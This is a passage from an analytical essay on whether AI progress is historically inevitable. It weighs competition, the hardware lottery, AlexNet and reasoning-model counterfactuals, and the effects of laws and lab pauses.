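Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives a more careful account of competition in an interview, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. He thinks new technology gives societies options without forcing them to do anything, but military and economic rivalry favours the societies that take those options, and the others lose power or have to copy them. Japan had limited its technological development for centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open its ports. Within 15 years it had begun a desperate effort to catch up.

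The strength of this pressure depends on how much adopters gain. Suppose a country without some technology grows by 2% a year and its rival, which has the technology, grows by 3%. If their economies start at the same size, the rival's will be twice as large after about 71 years. If the rival grows by 10% a year, it will be twice as large after about nine years. Barnett and his co-founders exempt cloning because they see it as roughly the slow case, whereas they see AI as the fast one. Their conclusion about AI therefore depends on a forecast of its economic effects, which we can't get from the history of other technologies.

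Selection can also act only on technologies that already exist. Japan adopted steamships because other countries had built them, so the episode is evidence about how technologies spread, not how they originate. Japan's long isolation also shows that a society can resist adopting a technology for a long time when no stronger rival threatens it. Selection therefore makes AI development robust to some changes and vulnerable to others. If one company closes, its competitors still have the same reasons to continue, but a treaty that the main rivals could enforce would remove many of those reasons.

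Critics of determinism often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. They argue that if he had judged it genuine, a nuclear war might have followed. His superiors might still have waited for radar to confirm the attack, so one wrong report would not necessarily have started a war. But the case shows how a small change might have large effects. In a world recovering from nuclear war, nobody would have trained GPT-4 in 2022, however strong the incentives had been beforehand.

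Dafoe doesn't claim that everything is fixed. As a doctoral student, he was surprised that his department dismissed technological determinism as a position nobody seriously held. Its researchers studied how people had made particular decisions, and at that scale they found dead ends and competing visions of what a bicycle or an aeroplane should be. Dafoe wanted to explain trends that last for decades. He notes that the economies of Germany and Japan returned to their prewar paths within ten years of the Second World War. Their total output was robust to the war, but their governments and armies were not, so the answer again depends partly on how finely we describe the outcome.

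### Belief in inevitability

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest largely on views of history, which technical expertise can't settle. One of their examples is Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and computer scientist, who said in 1983 that he was more certain that superhuman machine intelligence would arrive than of how anyone would build it. He treated the outcome as robust and the technical route as open, which is a consistent position. But an earlier example shows the risk of drawing such conclusions from a trend. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become practically infinite by 2025.

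Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. Arthur had warned that expectations with little basis could become self-fulfilling in a market, and the same could happen here. If governments and investors race because they expect their rivals to, the competition Dafoe describes depends partly on their beliefs and could weaken if those beliefs changed. But it would be hard for any one of them to change alone, because it would still have to worry about the others.

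### Capabilities and consequences

For the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejecting technological determinism is a core premise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI's benefits and harms come from its deployment, which individuals, companies and governments can influence at many points. The social effects emerge from interactions between people and machines, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. For example, AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not materialize.

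Narayanan and Kapoor accept that technical progress is easier to predict than its effects on society. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a description of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. This fits the idea that capabilities are more robust than their consequences, but it is only one forecast, and people remember it because much of it came true. Kokotajlo also wrote it after OpenAI had released GPT-3, an early large language model. His success therefore suggests that the technical path was fairly predictable from 2021 onwards, but it is weak evidence about whether a replay from 2005 would have reached large language models at all.

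Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with Mechanize less about whether developers will build capable systems than about what happens afterwards. The essay *ai is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because a slow transition can still be unlike any before it. If that is right, both sides' historical comparisons are weaker, since telephones and jet engines would be poor guides to whether AI is inevitable, and electricity would be a poor guide to how much control people will have over AI's effects.

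### Could another laboratory have done it?

One test of robustness to small perturbations is how soon a second laboratory would have done what the first one did. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed its own about ten weeks later. By the end of February 2025, Alibaba, Google, Moonshot AI, xAI and Anthropic had each released one.

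The later six of the seven laboratories had already seen the first one's model, so seven successes in under six months are not a clear case of independent discovery. OpenAI kept most of its method secret, but it announced that the model had learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts, and that longer thinking gave better answers. Competitors learned from this where to look, much as other governments learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its own method in detail, which helped anyone who was still behind.

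But DeepSeek's work was partly independent. It had described a reinforcement-learning method for training models on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's release. Ten weeks would also have been a short time to do such a project from nothing. It seems likely that several laboratories were already working towards reasoning models and that OpenAI's announcement made them hurry. Without OpenAI, the first reasoning model might have come months later, but probably not many years later.

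The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. This is the time other developers need to catch up when they can study the leading laboratory's products and sometimes train their own models on its outputs. If that laboratory disappeared, the delay could be longer than four months, because other developers might progress more slowly without a leader to follow. It could also be shorter, because another closed laboratory may be less than four months behind and could hire the leader's staff and buy its chips.

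Epoch AI also counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. No model had locked in the kind of lead that Arthur described. These changes are weaker evidence about companies, because a company can replace its own leading model. A field of skilful imitators could also change leaders as often as a field of independent inventors.

The laboratories also share much of their ancestry. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and one of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google. The laboratories learned from the same papers and buy similar chips. By the standard Powell applied to animals, they are close relatives. Their convergence shows that the next step is robust once the field has reached a certain point, but it is little evidence of whether the field had to reach that point.

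### Chips made for games

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at the huge numbers of simple calculations it required. Graphics chips, which companies had developed mainly for video games, could do many of these calculations at once. In 2007 Nvidia released software that made it much easier to use its graphics chips for other purposes.

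If nobody had played video games, modern AI could easily have arrived at a different time. Film studios and scientists also wanted fast parallel computing, but they were a much smaller market, and few investors would have paid to develop special chips for neural networks before the networks had proved useful. Game players' purchases funded the development of fast parallel chips before then. However, removing video games from history is a large perturbation. A small one, such as the failure of Nvidia, would have left other manufacturers with the same customers.

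The lottery may have had more influence on the technical route. Once researchers have chips that are good at multiplying large tables of numbers, methods that use this operation get better results and attract more researchers, and manufacturers then design their next chips for them. These increasing returns could keep a rival approach from getting a proper test. As with nuclear reactors, though, nobody knows how good the neglected approach would have become. Dafoe thinks many claims of path dependence in technology are overstated, because the winning path was often more viable.

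The history of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, offers evidence of both robustness and fragility. Eight researchers at Google introduced it in 2017. Earlier language networks had mostly read a sentence one word at a time, which wasted the power of graphics chips. The transformer instead uses attention, a technique that lets every word draw directly on every other, so a chip can process a whole passage at once during training. Researchers in Montreal had used attention for translation in 2014, and a month before the Google paper, a team at Facebook published a different translation network that also processed words in parallel. Without the eight Google researchers, somebody else would very probably have found a design that suited the chips. That design might not have been the transformer, and nobody can say with confidence how well an alternative would have worked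 at a much larger scale.

Drago places more weight on decisions than on designs. He argues that Google gave up profit by publishing the transformer, that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return, and that it released ChatGPT although most people inside the company didn't expect it to succeed. He concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. The choices do look contingent, but "decades" seems too much. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, so some company would probably have released a popular chatbot soon even if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT in November 2022. Drago supports his figure by noting that experts now expect general AI much sooner than they did in 2020, but this is a change in their beliefs, and it has many causes besides these three decisions.

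### If AlexNet had missed the contest

AlexNet is a good subject for a minimal rewrite. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network, in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct answer for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The result persuaded many computer vision researchers to switch to neural networks within a year or two.

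If Krizhevsky had fallen ill that summer and the team had missed the deadline, the photographs, the graphics chips and the training method would still have existed, and so would other people who knew how to use them. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already trained similar networks on graphics chips and had won a contest for recognizing traffic signs in 2011. Yann LeCun's group at New York University had worked on such networks for years. Entrants also had a good reason to try something else, because the older methods had stopped improving. The best of them did no better on ImageNet in 2012 than the 2011 winner.

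Dafoe argues that the main ideas behind neural networks had to wait for cheap computing power, and that a long delay became unlikely once any doctoral student could afford to experiment with it. AlexNet fits this well, because Krizhevsky trained it in about a week on two graphics cards sold for gaming. If each contest from 2013 to 2015 had a 50% chance of attracting a comparable entry, the chance that none appeared would be $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$. At 30% a year, it would be $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$. Both rates are guesses, but the list of people who were ready makes 50% more plausible than 30%, and the Toronto team itself could have entered in 2013.

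It is harder to know whether a delay of a year or two would have shrunk or grown by now. Chips for gaming would have kept improving, so researchers who started later would have had better hardware and could have made up some of the lost time. But AlexNet attracted money and students to the field, which would have arrived later. A short delay in 2012 could therefore still be a delay of a year or so today, though there is no obvious reason for it to have become much longer.

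Changing this event has a larger effect on who leads AI development. Google hired all three members of the Toronto team in 2013 by buying their small company, and Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. If another group had made the breakthrough, different people would have had the reputation to attract investors and colleagues. OpenAI might not have existed, or might have had different leaders, and the same is true of the companies that its former employees founded. A missed deadline could have led to much the same technology a little later, but developed by different organisations with different attitudes to safety.

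### Laws and pauses

Laws seem to depend even more on particular decisions. In September 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take specific precautions, including the ability to shut a model down. A different decision by one person would have made it law. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, which restored part of the vetoed bill. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024 and the US Congress did not, although people in both places were using much the same models. Like railway gauges, these laws differ between countries in ways that the technology alone can't explain.

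In August and September 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved a planned release. These pauses were real disruptions to a leading laboratory, so they could eventually provide better evidence than an imagined illness. If the other companies kept to their earlier pace, that would suggest that the field's progress doesn't depend on any single company. The evidence would have to come from models whose training started after the pauses, because the companies must have begun work on the models they released in the following weeks well before the pauses.

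Even then the comparison will be imperfect. A laboratory doesn't stop at random, and whatever worried OpenAI may have made its rivals more cautious too. If the whole field slowed down, it would be hard to tell how much was due to OpenAI's absence and how much to shared concern. A pause by one company is also a much smaller perturbation than an enforced agreement among all of them, which would test whether AI development can keep the same pace when the competition itself changes.
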